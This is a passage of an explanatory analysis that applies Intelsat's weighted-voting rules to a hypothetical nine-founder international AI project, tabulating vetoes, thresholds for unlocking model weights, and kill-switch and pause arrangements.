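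If all the Europeans objected, the United States could get only 8.5 points from other members, and the decision failed. But on some of the most urgent matters, including the type of satellite, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days. The United States could then get enough points from Canada, Australia and Japan, so the Europeans could only delay the decision.

The permanent rules capped each governor on the board at 40 percent of the votes and divided any excess equally among the others. A decision needed the support of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, however many votes they held.

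The last row of the table applies these permanent rules to an AI project with nine founders. It assumes that only founders vote, that the United States has 40 percent of the votes, and that the other eight have 7.5 percent each.

| Rule | What the United States needs to pass a decision | What it needs to block one | What the others need to block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat 1964, ordinary matters | No one else | No one else | They cannot |
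| Intelsat 1964, important matters | 12.5 more points | No one else | More than 26.5 of their 39 points |
| Some of those matters after 60 days | 8.5 more points | No one else | More than 30.5 of their 39 points |
| Permanent rules, nine-founder AI project | Four of the other eight | Three of the other eight | Five of the eight |

Under the permanent rules, the United States loses the kind of veto it has at the IMF, because six other founders can outvote it. Outvoting it would be easier than overriding the largest member at Intelsat, which took nearly all the other governors on a board designed to have about twenty or more. The United States might refuse to join an AI project on such terms. It would probably insist on at least a veto over releasing the weights, since a mistaken release could not be undone.

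### Control against capture

Every control that lets members stop the project can also help one of them paralyse it or take it over. The clearest example is the rule for unlocking the weights.

| Founders needed to unlock the model | Founders who can block it by refusing |
|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 9 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 |
| 6 of 9 | 4 |
| 8 of 9 | 2 |
| 9 of 9 | 1 |

The number of founders needed to approve a decision and the number needed to block it always add up to ten. Raising the first number makes it harder for a small group to capture the AI but easier for one to paralyse the project, so drafters have to choose which danger to accept for each decision. For a dangerous new model, paralysis is usually better than capture, so unlocking it should require approval from many founders, and copying the weights out of the project should require even more.

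Stopping the project should be easier, but not too easy. Suppose each founder independently has a 2 percent chance in any year of using its kill switch wrongly, perhaps to extract money or because hackers have gained control of it. If any one founder can stop the project, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown is about 17 percent a year. If two must act together, it falls to about 1.3 percent, but the project would then keep running if only one founder noticed a real danger.

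One compromise would let a single founder pause the project for three days and require a second founder's consent to extend the pause to a month. Restarting the project after that would require the consent of six founders. A founder could abuse the short pause by using it repeatedly, so the charter might limit each founder to one a year unless auditors found that the first was justified. The longer pause would be risky if a rival outside the project were close behind, because two founders could give that rival a month to pull ahead.
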